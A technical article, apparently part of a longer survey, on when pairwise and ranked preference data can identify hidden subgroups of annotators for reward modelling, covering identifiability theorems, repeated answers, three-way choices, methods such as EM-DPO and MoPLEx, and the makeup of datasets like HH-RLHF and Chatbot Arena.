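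Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, seem to contradict this theorem. They studied datasets in which some people rank their l₁ favourite items and others rank a given subset of l₂ items, and proved that a mixture of k subgroups is not identifiable if

l₁ + l₂ ≤ 2k − 1

For two subgroups, the limit is 3. Pairwise comparisons have l₂ = 2, so the mixture remains unidentified for any number of items, even if the dataset also records some people's first choice among all the items (l₁ = 1), because l₁ + l₂ is then only 3.

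Both theorems are correct, because they use different definitions. Zhao and Xia require a unique solution for every possible population, which they call strict identifiability, so one exception is enough to prove failure. Zhang and colleagues give such an exception in their own appendix. Let two equally large subgroups have strengths

(t, t, 1, 1, …) and (1/t, 1/t, 1, 1, …)

for some positive t other than 1. Every win rate is 50%. The rates are also all 50% if the strengths are (t, 1/t, 1, 1, …) and (1/t, t, 1, 1, …), although in the first population everyone is indifferent between the first two responses and in the second population nobody is. In terms of rewards, both populations consist of exact opposites, and generic identification sets them aside.

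Opposed subgroups of unequal size are also exceptions, as in the earlier 70/30 example. With five responses, the possible populations fill a nine-dimensional space, and those with two opposed subgroups form a five-dimensional surface within it (four rewards and a share). The theorem doesn't list all the exceptions, so an analyst can't use it to confirm that a given population isn't one of them.

Pairwise data can therefore identify the subgroups in a typical mixture of two Bradley-Terry subgroups, but strict identification fails because some such mixtures remain unidentified.

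### Rewards that depend on features

Language-model datasets rarely contain five responses to one prompt with all ten pairs compared, so the assumption that rewards are weighted sums of features is more useful in practice. It also allows a more explicit result. Suppose there are finitely many subgroups, each with its own weights. The win rates identify the number of subgroups, their shares and their weights if

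- no two subgroups have exactly opposite weights,
- no subgroup is indifferent to every feature, and
- the feature differences fill an open set, meaning that around at least one pair the analyst can find pairs that differ slightly from it in every direction.

The argument uses h, the logistic function minus one half. Suppose two populations produced the same win rates. Subtracting one set of rates from the other gives

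c₁ h(b₁·v) + c₂ h(b₂·v) + … = 0

for every available feature difference v. Each b is a list of weights that occurs in either population, and each c is the difference between the populations in net support for it. Because h(−d) = −h(d), opposite weights can be merged into one term, so no two of the remaining lists are equal or opposite, and none is zero.

The logistic function is analytic, so a sum of this kind that is zero on an open set is zero everywhere. The equation must therefore also hold for feature differences far larger than any in the data. Take a direction in which the subgroups' reward gaps all have different sizes, and move outwards along it. At a distance t, a subgroup whose gap grows at rate a contributes

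h(at) = 1/2 − e^(−at) + e^(−2at) − …

If the whole sum is zero, the constant parts must cancel. Among the remaining terms, the one with the smallest a shrinks most slowly. Far enough out, the other terms combined are too small to cancel it, so its coefficient c must be zero. Repeating the argument without that term shows that every c is zero, so the two populations have the same net support for every list of weights.

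A subgroup's net support equals its share if nobody has the opposite weights. An analyst can check this from the data, because the net supports add up to 100% only if no subgroup is indifferent and no two subgroups have opposite weights.

The same conditions occur in the theory of neural networks. Since h(d) = ½ tanh(d/2), the win rate of a mixture has the form of a network with one hidden layer and one unit per subgroup. Sussmann proved in 1992 that the weights of such a network are unique up to renumbering the units and flipping signs, if no unit is redundant. Shares can't be negative, which rules out the sign flips.

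Gautier and Kitamura assume that everyone's weights lie in the same half of the space. This also excludes opposites, but it is more restrictive. For example, three subgroups whose weights on two features point 120 degrees apart include no opposites, yet no half of the plane contains all three. However, the half-space assumption covers any distribution of weights, not only a finite number of subgroups.

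The open-set condition fails if features take only a few values. If bluntness is either present or absent, every informative pair has the same contrast, so there is only one win rate from which to determine a share and two weights. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows that even for a single person, and even if the answers contain no noise, for many distributions of pairs a learner can predict new choices well but cannot recover the weights without strong modelling assumptions. A learner who chooses which pairs to ask about can recover them. For a mixture, predicting the pooled choices well is even weaker evidence that the weights are right.

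### Unique but nearly invisible

The argument for uniqueness relied on extrapolating to huge reward gaps. Real responses to the same prompt often differ only slightly, and for small gaps the logistic function is close to a straight line:

σ(x) = 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + x⁵/480 − …

All the information about subgroups comes from the curvature. If the curve were exactly straight, the win rates would identify only the average weight, and no analysis could separate the subgroups.

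Suppose the only feature is bluntness, and a share w of the population gives it a weight of b₁ and the rest a weight of b₂. For two responses that differ by t units of bluntness, the win rate is

P(t) = 1/2 + M₁t/4 − M₃t³/48 + M₅t⁵/480 − …, where M_k = w b₁^k + (1 − w) b₂^k

The three unknowns are w, b₁ and b₂, but the linear and cubic terms give only two equations, so the analyst also has to measure the fifth-order term. For a reward gap of 1, that term is at most 1/480, or about 0.002. For a deviation of this size to be twice the standard error of a win rate near 50%, the analyst needs 480² (about 230,000) answers on one pair.

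Even this is optimistic, because the analyst has to detect the difference between the fifth-order terms of rival populations. These three populations have the same linear and cubic terms:

| Contrast in bluntness | Everyone has weight 0.2 | 71% have 0.6, 29% have −0.8 | 67% have 0.8, 33% have −1 | Answers needed to tell the first population from the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 54.98% | 54.98% | 54.96% | 24 million |
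| 2 units | 59.87% | 59.69% | 59.44% | 53,000 |
| 3 units | 64.57% | 63.67% | 62.70% | 2,700 |
| 5 units | 73.11% | 68.55% | 65.69% | 160 |

(The exact shares are 5/7 and 2/7 in the second population, and 2/3 and 1/3 in the third. The last column gives the number of answers for which the difference is twice its standard error.)

In the first population, everyone mildly likes bluntness. In the last, a third of people dislike it more than anyone else likes it. To tell the two apart from answers on one pair, a developer would need 24 million answers if the responses differ by one unit, but only 160 if they differ by five. A developer who wants to find subgroups should therefore compare responses that differ a lot. One such comparison isn't enough, because a uniform population with a weight of 0.13 would also produce 65.7% at five units. Only its lower win rate at one unit, 53.2%, would distinguish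 it from the last population.

Subgroups that differ on several features are easier to separate. Each subgroup contributes the cube of a weighted sum of the features to the cubic term, and a sum of such cubes can be split into its parts in only one way if no subgroup's weights are a linear combination of the others'. The earlier example of two subgroups that both value accuracy but disagree about bluntness meets this condition. The linear term then separates each subgroup's size from the strength of its preferences, so the fifth-order term is no longer needed. At a reward gap of 1, the cubic term can be as large as 1/48, which takes about 2,300 answers to detect instead of 230,000.

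### The wrong curve or the wrong number of subgroups

If the evidence for subgroups is a deviation of a fraction of a percentage point, a small mistake in the model can imitate it. Suppose all annotators have the same weights, but 10% of answers are random clicks. The win rate for a reward gap of d is then

0.9 σ(d) + 0.05 = 0.95 σ(d) + 0.05 σ(−d)

The right-hand side is the win rate of a population in which 5% of people want the exact opposite of what everyone else wants. The two sides are equal at every d, so an analyst who doesn't allow for careless answers may report a small dissenting subgroup that doesn't exist. More data will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

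The choice of noise curve has a similar effect. Fang and colleagues list the Thurstone-Mosteller model among the standard alternatives to Bradley-Terry. It replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, which has almost the same shape. When the two curves have the same slope at zero, a reward gap of 1 gives a win rate of 73.1% under the logistic curve and 73.5% under the normal curve. The difference, about 0.35 percentage points, is larger than the fifth-order term. If real annotators follow the normal curve, an analyst who assumes the logistic curve can mistake this difference for a mixture.

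An analyst might detect a wrong model from its poor fit, but only if there are many more win rates than unknowns. With two subgroups and five responses, there are 10 win rates and 9 unknowns, so almost any wrong model will fit well. With ten responses, there are 45 win rates and 19 unknowns, which leaves 26 checks on the model.

Assuming the wrong number of subgroups is equally hard to notice. With small reward gaps and one feature, two subgroups can often reproduce the first three terms of a population with five. The analyst would then report two subgroups with intermediate preferences that may match nobody's. If the analyst assumes too many subgroups, the fitted model splits real ones. *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues, 2026) generated noisy data from two equal-sized groups and then fitted four. The estimated shares were 39.7%, 39.4%,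 10.6% and 10.3%, and the fit improved because the extra groups absorbed some of the noise.

### Two simulated coffee drinkers

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to separate annotators without IDs. It simulated two people comparing coffees served at random temperatures. One liked iced coffee and gave 40% of the answers, and the other liked hot coffee and gave 60%. A model with a single reward learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither wanted. A model that treated the annotator's identity as a hidden variable with two possible values recovered both sets of preferences.

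The conditions were close to ideal. The two annotators disagreed about ice but both disliked extreme temperatures, so they were not exact opposites. The pairs covered the whole range of temperatures. The preferences were very strong, with a reward gap between the two favourite temperatures of 12.5 for the annotator who liked hot coffee and 200 for the other.

The same approach failed in a larger experiment with text. The simulated annotators were language models trained on short sentences (up to 20 tokens, or word pieces) and on long ones (30 to 50 tokens). Each had an equal chance of answering any of 32,768 comparisons. Dumoulin and colleagues don't identify the cause, but one possibility is that equal numbers of annotators with opposite length preferences are close to the case in which identification fails. A more complex model and relatively few comparisons could also explain the result.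 Even in the coffee example, the method had to be given the number of annotators, which was two.

### Four groups of sushi eaters

Aledo and colleagues tried a more ambitious method on real preferences. It assumes that all members of a group share one strict ranking of the items, and it searches for the rankings and group sizes that minimize the sum of absolute differences between the predicted and observed pair rates. On simulated data with up to 24 items, the error fell sharply until the assumed number of groups reached the true number and more slowly after that, although noise made this change less clear.

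They then applied it to the survey of ten kinds of sushi that Zhao and colleagues also used. They reduced its 5,000 rankings to a table of 45 pair rates and discarded everything else. A single ranking missed the observed rates by 34 percentage points on average, and four groups missed them by 2.7. These were the groups:

| Share | Top three | Bottom two |
|---|---|---|
| 40.7% | Fatty tuna, tuna, tuna roll | Cucumber roll, sea urchin |
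| 30.9% | Fatty tuna, sea urchin, egg | Tuna, cucumber roll |
| 17.7% | Sea urchin, cucumber roll, tuna | Egg, fatty tuna |
| 10.7% | Salmon roe, shrimp, sea eel | Egg, squid |

Different sets of groups can fit the same table of pair rates. In a four-item example from Aledo and colleagues, one table can be divided exactly into two groups of 90% and 10% or into three of 50%, 40% and 10%. They still conclude that the table retains enough information to recover interpretable preference patterns.

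The 17.7% group is especially doubtful. Its ranking is the largest group's ranking reversed, except that tuna and egg are swapped. The two groups disagree on 34 of the 45 pairs. On those pairs, the smaller group cancels out an equal number of people in the larger one, so together they have the same effect as 35.4% of the population answering at random. The method assumes that people follow their group's ranking without error, but real people are inconsistent and don't fall into four exact rankings, which pulls the pair rates towards 50%. A model made of strict rankings can produce that pull only by including people who disagree. Aledo and colleagues themselves describe this group as a "compensatory counterweight" to the dominant trend.

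According to the model, more than one person in six puts fatty tuna last. An easy test of whether the group exists is to compare that share with the share in the original survey. Aledo and colleagues evaluated the groups by their fit to the pair table and didn't compare them with the individual rankings.

The number of groups is also debatable. Four was chosen because the improvement seemed to level off after that, but the fourth group removed 44% of the remaining error and the fifth removed another 39%, so there is no sharp break after four.

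### Ideal points

Another restriction limits which preferences people can have, rather than how many kinds of people there are. In an ideal-point model, every response has a position on one or more scales, every person has a favourite position, and each person prefers the response closer to it. In *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Tatli, Chen and Vinayak (2024) study what can be learned about a population under this model when each person answers only one comparison.

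The point halfway between two responses divides the people who prefer one from the people who prefer the other. With several scales, this point becomes a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. A win rate is the share of people on one side of this boundary. The boundaries for all pairs cut the space into regions. In *Learning Preference Distributions From Pairwise Comparisons*, Tatli, Chen and Vinayak aim to learn the share of people in each region. People in the same region answer every comparison the same way, so comparisons among these responses can't locate them more precisely.

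Suppose a gentle, a measured and a blunt response are at 0, 4 and 10 on a scale of bluntness. The midpoints are 2, 5 and 7. Consider two populations, one divided into camps at 0 and 10, and one of moderates at 4 and 6:

| Population | Gentle beats measured | Gentle beats blunt | Measured beats blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0, half at 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half at 4, half at 6 | 0% | 50% | 100% |

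Comparing only the gentle and blunt responses gives the same result in both populations. Adding the measured response distinguishes the populations, because the moderates prefer it to at least one extreme and the camps are split over it. Subtracting successive win rates gives the share of people in each region: 50%, 0%, 0% and 50% for the camps, and 0%, 50%, 50% and 0% for the moderates.

Opposed camps are identifiable here because their preferences are not exact opposites. If a person's ideal is θ and the reward for a response at x is −(x − θ)², the reward equals 2θx − x² plus a constant. The weight on x differs between people, but the weight on x² is −1 for everyone. No two people can therefore have exactly opposite weights, and everyone's weights lie in the same half of the space, as Gautier and Kitamura require.

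On a single scale where all the midpoints differ, there are also exactly as many unknowns as win rates. The n responses create n(n − 1)/2 + 1 regions, and their shares add up to 1, which leaves n(n − 1)/2 unknowns. With two scales, there are more unknowns than win rates. Three responses that don't lie on a line create six regions, one for each possible ranking, so three win rates have to determine five unknowns. Regions on opposite sides of the centre contain people with reversed rankings, so the earlier exchange of abc and cba for acb and bca again leaves the win rates unchanged. Four responses create 18 regions but supply only six win rates. Adding responses divides the population more finely but never determines the share in every region.

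The developer also has to know where each response lies on the scale, and the model has to describe people's preferences correctly. It suits traits like bluntness or length, where people can want a moderate amount, better than accuracy, which nearly everyone wants more of. The assumption of a single scale can be partly tested. People whose ideal is below 2 prefer the gentle response to the measured one, and people whose ideal is below 5 prefer it to the blunt one. The second group includes the first, so the gentle response must win at least as often against the blunt response as against the measured one. If it wins less often, no population on that scale could have produced the data.

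## What do repeated answers or three-way choices add?

A developer who is still collecting data can make subgroups easier to find without asking annotators about themselves. The developer can link each person's answers with an annotator ID, or show three responses instead of two and ask for the best.

### The same question twice

Code an answer as +1 if the annotator picks A and −1 if the annotator picks B, and let m be a person's average answer. Assume that a person's two answers to the same question are independent draws around m. Their product then averages m² for that person and E[m²] over the population. If μ is the population's average answer, the covariance of the two answers is

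Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[m²] − μ² = variance of m = τ

The covariance therefore equals the persistent disagreement that anonymous answers leave undetermined. Saravanan and colleagues prove this identity and also express it in terms of disagreement rates. The probability that two people disagree, minus the probability that one person gives two different answers, is τ/2.

Suppose a population is split evenly between two camps with opposite reward gaps of 2, so that members choose A with probability 0.881 in one camp and 0.119 in the other. Two people drawn at random disagree 50% of the time, but one person asked twice gives different answers only 2 × 0.881 × 0.119 = 21% of the time. The difference is 29 percentage points, so τ is 0.58. If everyone chose A with probability 0.5, both figures would be 50% and τ would be 0.

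Linking answers from the same person can greatly reduce the data needed. In the previous section, it took 24 million anonymous answers about responses one unit apart to distinguish a population that mildly likes bluntness from one in which a third of people strongly dislike it. τ is 0 in the first population and 0.16 in the second. If about 160 people answered that same pair twice, the difference would be twice its standard error.

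Repeats don't reveal how many people have no preference, because someone who clicks at random also gives two different answers half the time. An "I can't choose" button reveals that directly, as the share of people who press it. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats identify τ but not this share, and that the button does the reverse, so a developer who wants both quantities needs both kinds of data. Their simulation of three kinds of contested pair started with 512 anonymous answers per pair and added 2 to 64 repeated answers, 2 to 64 answers with an abstention option, or both. With repeats alone, the decision rule confused pairs on which people had no preference with pairs on which they were merely noisy. With abstentions alone, it confused noise with stable division. It reliably chose the right action for all three kinds only when it had both. Their general guarantee requires far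 more data. For one pair with the simulation's settings and a 5% risk of error, it requires about 9,100 repeated answers, 570 answers with the abstention option and 36,000 anonymous ones.

### From disagreement to subgroups

Persistent disagreement on a pair doesn't determine the sizes or preferences of the groups that disagree. If 70% of people choose A with probability 0.8 and the other 30% with probability 0.2, the win rate is 62% and τ is 0.30. Both figures are the same if half the population chooses A with probability 0.895 and the other half with probability 0.345. A third answer from each person distinguishes the two cases. In the first population, 29.8% of people choose A exactly twice out of three times, compared with 24.3% in the second. About 280 people are enough to detect this difference at two standard errors.

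If a person chooses A with probability p, they choose it j times in a row with probability p^j, so t answers per person identify the population averages of p, p², and so on up to p^t. These averages, called moments, are all that t answers to the same question can reveal. K subgroups have K win rates and K − 1 free shares, which makes 2K − 1 unknowns. To find them, 2K − 1 answers per person are necessary and sufficient.

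The solution for two subgroups is short. Any two win rates are the roots of some equation x² = ax + b. Averaging this equation over the population, and then averaging it again after multiplying both sides by x, gives

M₂ = aM₁ + b and M₃ = aM₂ + bM₁

where M_j is the average of p^j. In the 70/30 population, the three moments are 0.62, 0.46 and 0.3608, so a is 1 and b is −0.16. The roots are 0.8 and 0.2, and the larger subgroup's share is (0.62 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.7.

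Asking people the same question 19 times to find ten subgroups is impractical, so it is better to ask them different questions. Allman and colleagues base their results on Kruskal's theorem about three-way tables, which requires three sets of answers that are independent of one another once the person's subgroup is known. Two sets are not enough because a two-way table can generally be split into subgroups in many ways, whereas a three-way table can usually be split in only one.

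Each set may combine several questions. Four pairwise questions have 2⁴ = 16 possible answer patterns, so together they act like one question with 16 options. Kruskal's condition holds generically if two of the sets have at least K patterns each and the third contains at least one question. That takes 2⌈log₂K⌉ + 1 questions, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is three questions for two subgroups, five for four, and nine for ten.

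No Bradley-Terry assumption is needed. With two subgroups and three questions, the subgroups only need to have different win rates on every question. Subgroups with opposite preferences meet this requirement whenever neither is indifferent, so they become an easy case. But the analyst still has to know the number of subgroups, and comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns can again mislead. Allman and colleagues cite an example by Goodman with three subgroups and four yes-or-no questions. The model has 14 unknowns and the answers supply 15 numbers, but the tables of answer frequencies that the model can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many populations fit the same table.

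Once the analyst has each subgroup's win rates on a few questions, the answers to those questions can serve as imperfect labels of subgroup membership. The algebra for wrong labels then gives each subgroup's win rates on any other question the same people answered. A developer could therefore ask every annotator the same nine questions and divide the remaining pairs among the annotators. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (Oh and Shah, 2014) gives a practical algorithm for linked comparisons, which first recovers each subgroup's win rates from a three-way table and then fits rewards to them.

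### Memory and other links between answers

All these results assume that a person's answers are independent given the subgroup. Memory breaks this assumption. If a fraction c of people remember their first answer and simply repeat it, the covariance becomes

τ + c(1 − E[m²])

If everyone in a population were torn and 20% of them repeated their first answer from memory, the covariance would be 0.20. The analyst would report stable disagreement where there is none. Saravanan and colleagues' simulation used 0.15 as the threshold for personalising, so this error would be large enough to change the decision about whether to personalise.

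A developer can wait a few weeks before showing someone the same pair of responses again, or test the same contrast with a different prompt. Swapping the order of the responses also helps detect people who always click the one on the left. They look perfectly consistent if the order stays the same, but give opposite answers if it is reversed.

Using different prompts prevents people from repeating remembered answers, but it doesn't remove differences within a subgroup. If some people who like bluntness like it mildly and others strongly, one answer from a member helps predict that person's next answer, even within the subgroup. A model with two subgroups can't account for this correlation, so an analyst who adds subgroups until the model fits may end up with "mildly blunt" and "very blunt" subgroups. That description is useful for some decisions, but the number of subgroups would reflect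 how finely the model divides a continuous range of preference strength.

### One reward per person

With enough answers from one person, an analyst can estimate that person's preferences without using subgroups. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a person's weights follow from their choice probabilities if the pairs vary every feature independently. This requires at least as many pairs as features, and many more in practice, because a single answer is only a noisy sign of a choice probability. No annotator could answer enough pairs to cover 4,000 features.

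In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduce the data needed from each person by assuming that everyone's reward uses the same small set of learned features, much like the shared directions of Zhong and colleagues. The method learns these features from everyone's answers, then estimates each person's weights on them from that person's own answers. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights. A second version groups users into clusters, which requires less data per person but gives everyone in a cluster the same reward.

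### Choosing the best of three

If annotators answer only once, a developer can still ask a richer question. The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to three responses gives response i a probability of

e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3))

Suppose half the population assigns rewards of (2, 0, 0) to three responses and the other half assigns (−2, 0, 0). Across the whole population, every pairwise comparison splits 50/50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. When people choose among all three responses, the first group picks the first response 78.7% of the time and the second group picks it 6.3% of the time, for an average of 42.5%. An indifferent population would pick it 33.3% of the time.

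The two camps no longer cancel out in a three-way choice because an indifferent person picks the first response with probability one third, not one half, which leaves more room to rise than to fall. Liking the first response adds 45 percentage points to that probability, while disliking it subtracts 27. In a pair, the gain and the loss are both 38 points.

A three-way share of 42.5% could come from opposed camps, or from a population in which everybody has a reward of 0.39 for the first response and 0 for the others. In the second case, the first response would win 60% of its pairwise comparisons, so the three-way share and the pair rates together distinguish the two cases.

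For this purpose, asking the same person twice is more efficient than adding a third response. The table gives the number of people needed for two equal and opposed camps to differ from an indifferent population by two standard errors:

| Size of the reward gap in each camp | Each person answers one pair twice | Each person makes one three-way choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 120 |
| 1 | 84 | 880 |
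| 0.5 | 1,100 | 11,000 |

The three-way choice has one advantage, which is that memory cannot affect it. But it relies on the formula above, which fails when two of the responses are nearly the same. If everyone is torn between a blunt and a gentle answer, and the form offers one blunt answer and two near-copies of the gentle one, people who first decide on the tone will pick the blunt answer half the time. An analyst who trusts the formula will see 50% in both the pairs and the three-way choice and wrongly infer two groups with strong, opposite preferences.

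Three-way choices can add information even without the formula. If people have consistent rankings, someone who picks a from a, b and c must prefer a to both b and c. One choice therefore records two pairwise preferences of the same person, much as an annotator ID would. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero et al., 2026) compares a population in which all six rankings of three alternatives are equally common with one in which a is first for half the people and last for the other half. All pair rates are 50% in both populations, but a wins a third of the three-way choices in the first and half in the second. Pair rates and three-way choices together determine the variance of a's rank, which is 0.67 in the first population and 1 in the second.

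However, they also prove that, for any number k, some populations agree on every choice from k or fewer alternatives but differ on a choice from k + 1. Three responses are enough to identify everyone's preferences only if the analyst also assumes something about rewards.

### Conditions for identifying the whole distribution

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, supply such a result for rewards that are weighted sums of features. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it for language models, a single choice from each person identifies the distribution of weights across the population if

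- each choice is between at least three responses;
- the features of every response can vary slightly in all directions around zero;
- a person's weights are independent of the prompts and responses that person sees;
- the moments of the weights are finite and don't grow too fast (the Carleman condition, which normal and uniform distributions meet).

A case with one feature shows why the third response matters. Let the first response be t units blunter than the other two, and let M_k be the population average of b^k, where b is a person's weight on bluntness. The first response's share is then

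1/3 + 2M₁t/9 + M₂t²/27 − M₃t³/81 − …

The corresponding formula for pairs contains only odd powers of t, so it omits the even moments M₂, M₄ and so on. With three responses, every power appears, so an analyst could in principle work out the moments one after another from how the share changes as t moves away from zero. The Carleman condition ensures that the moments determine the distribution.

The theorem doesn't assume a particular number of subgroups, or even that distinct subgroups exist. The features need to vary only slightly. But its other conditions can fail when features are either present or absent, or when users write their own prompts.

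Estimation is also difficult. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) proves that the distribution function and quantiles of the weights are identified only irregularly under these conditions. Unlimited data would determine the share of people who dislike bluntness, but quadrupling the number of answers does not halve the error in estimating that share, as it usually would. Assuming a small, fixed number of subgroups can avoid this problem by leaving only a few numbers to estimate.

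### EM-DPO

EM-DPO, Chidambaram and colleagues' clustering method, accepts both linked answers and choices among three or more responses. It trains K copies of a language model, one for each assumed subgroup, by alternating between two steps.

1. The E-step, for "expectation", estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each subgroup. It multiplies the subgroup's current share by the probability that the subgroup's model gives to each of the annotator's choices, then rescales the results to add up to 1.
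2. The M-step, for "maximisation", sets each subgroup's new share to the average of these membership probabilities. It then trains each model with DPO on everyone's answers, weighting each annotator by the probability of belonging to that subgroup.

Linking several answers to the same annotator lets the method identify that annotator's subgroup with much more confidence. Suppose two subgroups are equally large, and their models assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to an annotator's choice. After one answer, the annotator belongs to the first subgroup with probability 0.8. After three such answers, the probability is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 0.985.

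The method can get stuck if all the copies start out identical and every annotator has the same membership probabilities, because both steps then leave the copies identical. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore start from a simpler clustering of the data, but acknowledge that the result depends on the starting point.

They tested three-way choices on the simulated personalities described earlier, two of which have exactly opposite weights. Each user again gave only one answer. These are the accuracies of the best model for each personality:

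| Training | First opposed personality | Second opposed personality | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with true labels | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option improved accuracy for the two personalities that cancel out in pairwise data, as the theory predicts, and slightly reduced it for the one that doesn't. But it closed only 28% of the gap to training with true labels for the first personality and 15% for the second. Part of the remaining gap is due to the larger dataset used to train the models with true labels. Another reason may be that a single choice gives little information about which subgroup a person belongs to, so the membership probabilities don't clearly favor one subgroup.

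This was not a clean test of the theorem by Fox and colleagues either. The phrases that users chose between had trait scores of −1, 0 or +1, so their features could not vary by small amounts. A three-way choice also carries more information than a two-way choice, whatever the preferences, which may account for some of the improvement.

A second experiment tested linked answers by simulating 1,500 users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The simulation used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in each country. Each user answered 32 questions by choosing between two options. EM-DPO did not receive the users' countries as input.

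| Training | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| DPO with true country labels | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

A single model that ignored countries averaged 73.0% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for EM-DPO and 74.0% for training with country labels. Because the labels added only one percentage point, these accuracies can't show how well EM-DPO separated the countries.

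EM-DPO produced larger reward margins between preferred and rejected answers than training with true labels. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it may have found hidden structure within countries. However, the simulation drew every answer from the distribution for the user's country, so users from the same country did not differ in any lasting way. This also made each user's answers independent given the country, whereas real people's answers to related political questions tend to be correlated.

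### Full rankings

A ranking of four responses links six pairwise preferences, but rankings can still be too short to identify subgroups. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that a mixture of k Plackett-Luce subgroups is not identifiable from rankings of m responses if m ≤ 2k − 1. Identifying two subgroups therefore requires rankings of at least four responses, and identifying four requires at least eight.

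The limit comes from populations in which every subgroup is indifferent among all the responses except one. A ranking then gives information only about the position of that response. The probabilities of the m possible positions add up to 1, so the data give m − 1 equations. The k subgroups have one unknown reward each and k − 1 unknown shares, or 2k − 1 unknowns in total, so there are too few equations whenever m is less than 2k.

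Most populations are not like this. The limit applies to strict identifiability, and Zhao, Piech and Xia also proved that generic identifiability extends to more subgroups. With rankings of ten responses, for example, generic identifiability holds for up to 24 subgroups, whereas strict identifiability is impossible for more than five. The limit is also consistent with the theorem by Fox and colleagues, which requires only three responses, because that theorem uses features to combine information from many different sets of responses, while the limit applies to a model that gives each response in a single set its own reward.

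*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what short rankings miss. In one population, half the people rank four responses ABCD and half rank them BADC. In another, half rank them ABDC and half BACD. Rankings of any three of the responses have the same distribution in both populations. These rankings show that people disagree about A versus B and about C versus D, but only a ranking of all four shows whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

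MoPLEx is meant to overcome the limit without collecting more answers. It uses a language model to write additional responses to each prompt, places them all below the ones that annotators ranked, and fits a Plackett-Luce mixture to the longer rankings with a procedure like EM-DPO's. Li and colleagues prove that k subgroups are identifiable if there are at least k additional responses and each subgroup gives them all different rewards.

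But no annotator ranks the additional responses. The theorem assumes that a subgroup's own rewards determine how often each response ends up near the top, whereas MoPLEx ranks the new responses last for everyone. Two populations that produce the same original rankings therefore also produce the same lengthened rankings, and no analysis of the lengthened rankings can distinguish them. As evidence that last place is realistic, Li and colleagues report that models trained on the original rankings scored over 81% of the generated responses below the existing ones. This suggests that last place is a reasonable approximation, but it adds no information about how subgroups differ.

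The additional responses may still make training work better. Li and colleagues tested MoPLEx on UltraFeedback, a dataset that ranks four responses to each prompt by helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. These four criteria served as the subgroups, so the experiment, like *MiCRo*'s, did not involve subgroups of people. The table gives the accuracy of pairwise predictions on new prompts:

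| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MoPLEx | 75.0% |
| MoPLEx with pairs instead of rankings | 71.6% |
| MoPLEx without generated responses | 70.7% |
| MoPLEx with one reward model instead of a mixture | 65.5% |
| Best earlier mixture of Bradley-Terry models | 60.6% |

Removing the generated responses lowered MoPLEx's score by 4.3 percentage points, less than half the drop from removing the mixture. Without those responses, MoPLEx still scored ten points higher than the best earlier mixture, even though four-way rankings are too short to strictly identify four subgroups.

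A second test used pairwise comparisons from twelve synthetic demographic profiles. MoPLEx matched 57.1% of the comparisons to the right profile, while the earlier mixtures matched 18% to 20%. A choice between two responses has only two outcomes, and a method can assign only one profile to each outcome. If the profiles were equally common and compared the same pairs, no method could correctly match more than two in twelve comparisons on average, or 17%. So either some profiles were much more common than others, or the prompts and responses contained clues to the profile. A developer who assigns prompts and responses to annotators at random would not have such clues.

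## Do existing preference datasets meet these conditions?

The older public datasets record little or nothing about who answered, so an analyst looking for subgroups in them must rely mainly on restrictions on the mixture. Several newer datasets identify annotators and describe them in detail, but they rarely include enough people's judgments of the same responses to reveal what a small subgroup prefers. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised fine-tuning, notes that few datasets have the features needed to learn personal preferences.

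### What each dataset records

HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, has about 170,000 pairs of chosen and rejected responses and no annotator IDs. Only one person judged each prompt, so the dataset doesn't contain a win rate for any pair. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that 28 people supplied more than 80% of the feedback in the study behind HH-RLHF. One of the 28 was Black, and none was 55 or older. If an analyst did find subgroups in such data, their measured sizes would be shares of answers, not of people, and a few prolific annotators could dominate them.

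Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie. The ties give some evidence of how many visitors have no preference. A 2023 release of about 33,000 conversations includes anonymous user IDs, but the average user cast only two or three votes, which is too few for most personalised methods. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites a finding that about ten comparisons are enough to estimate one person's weights on shared features, once a model has learned those features from many other people.

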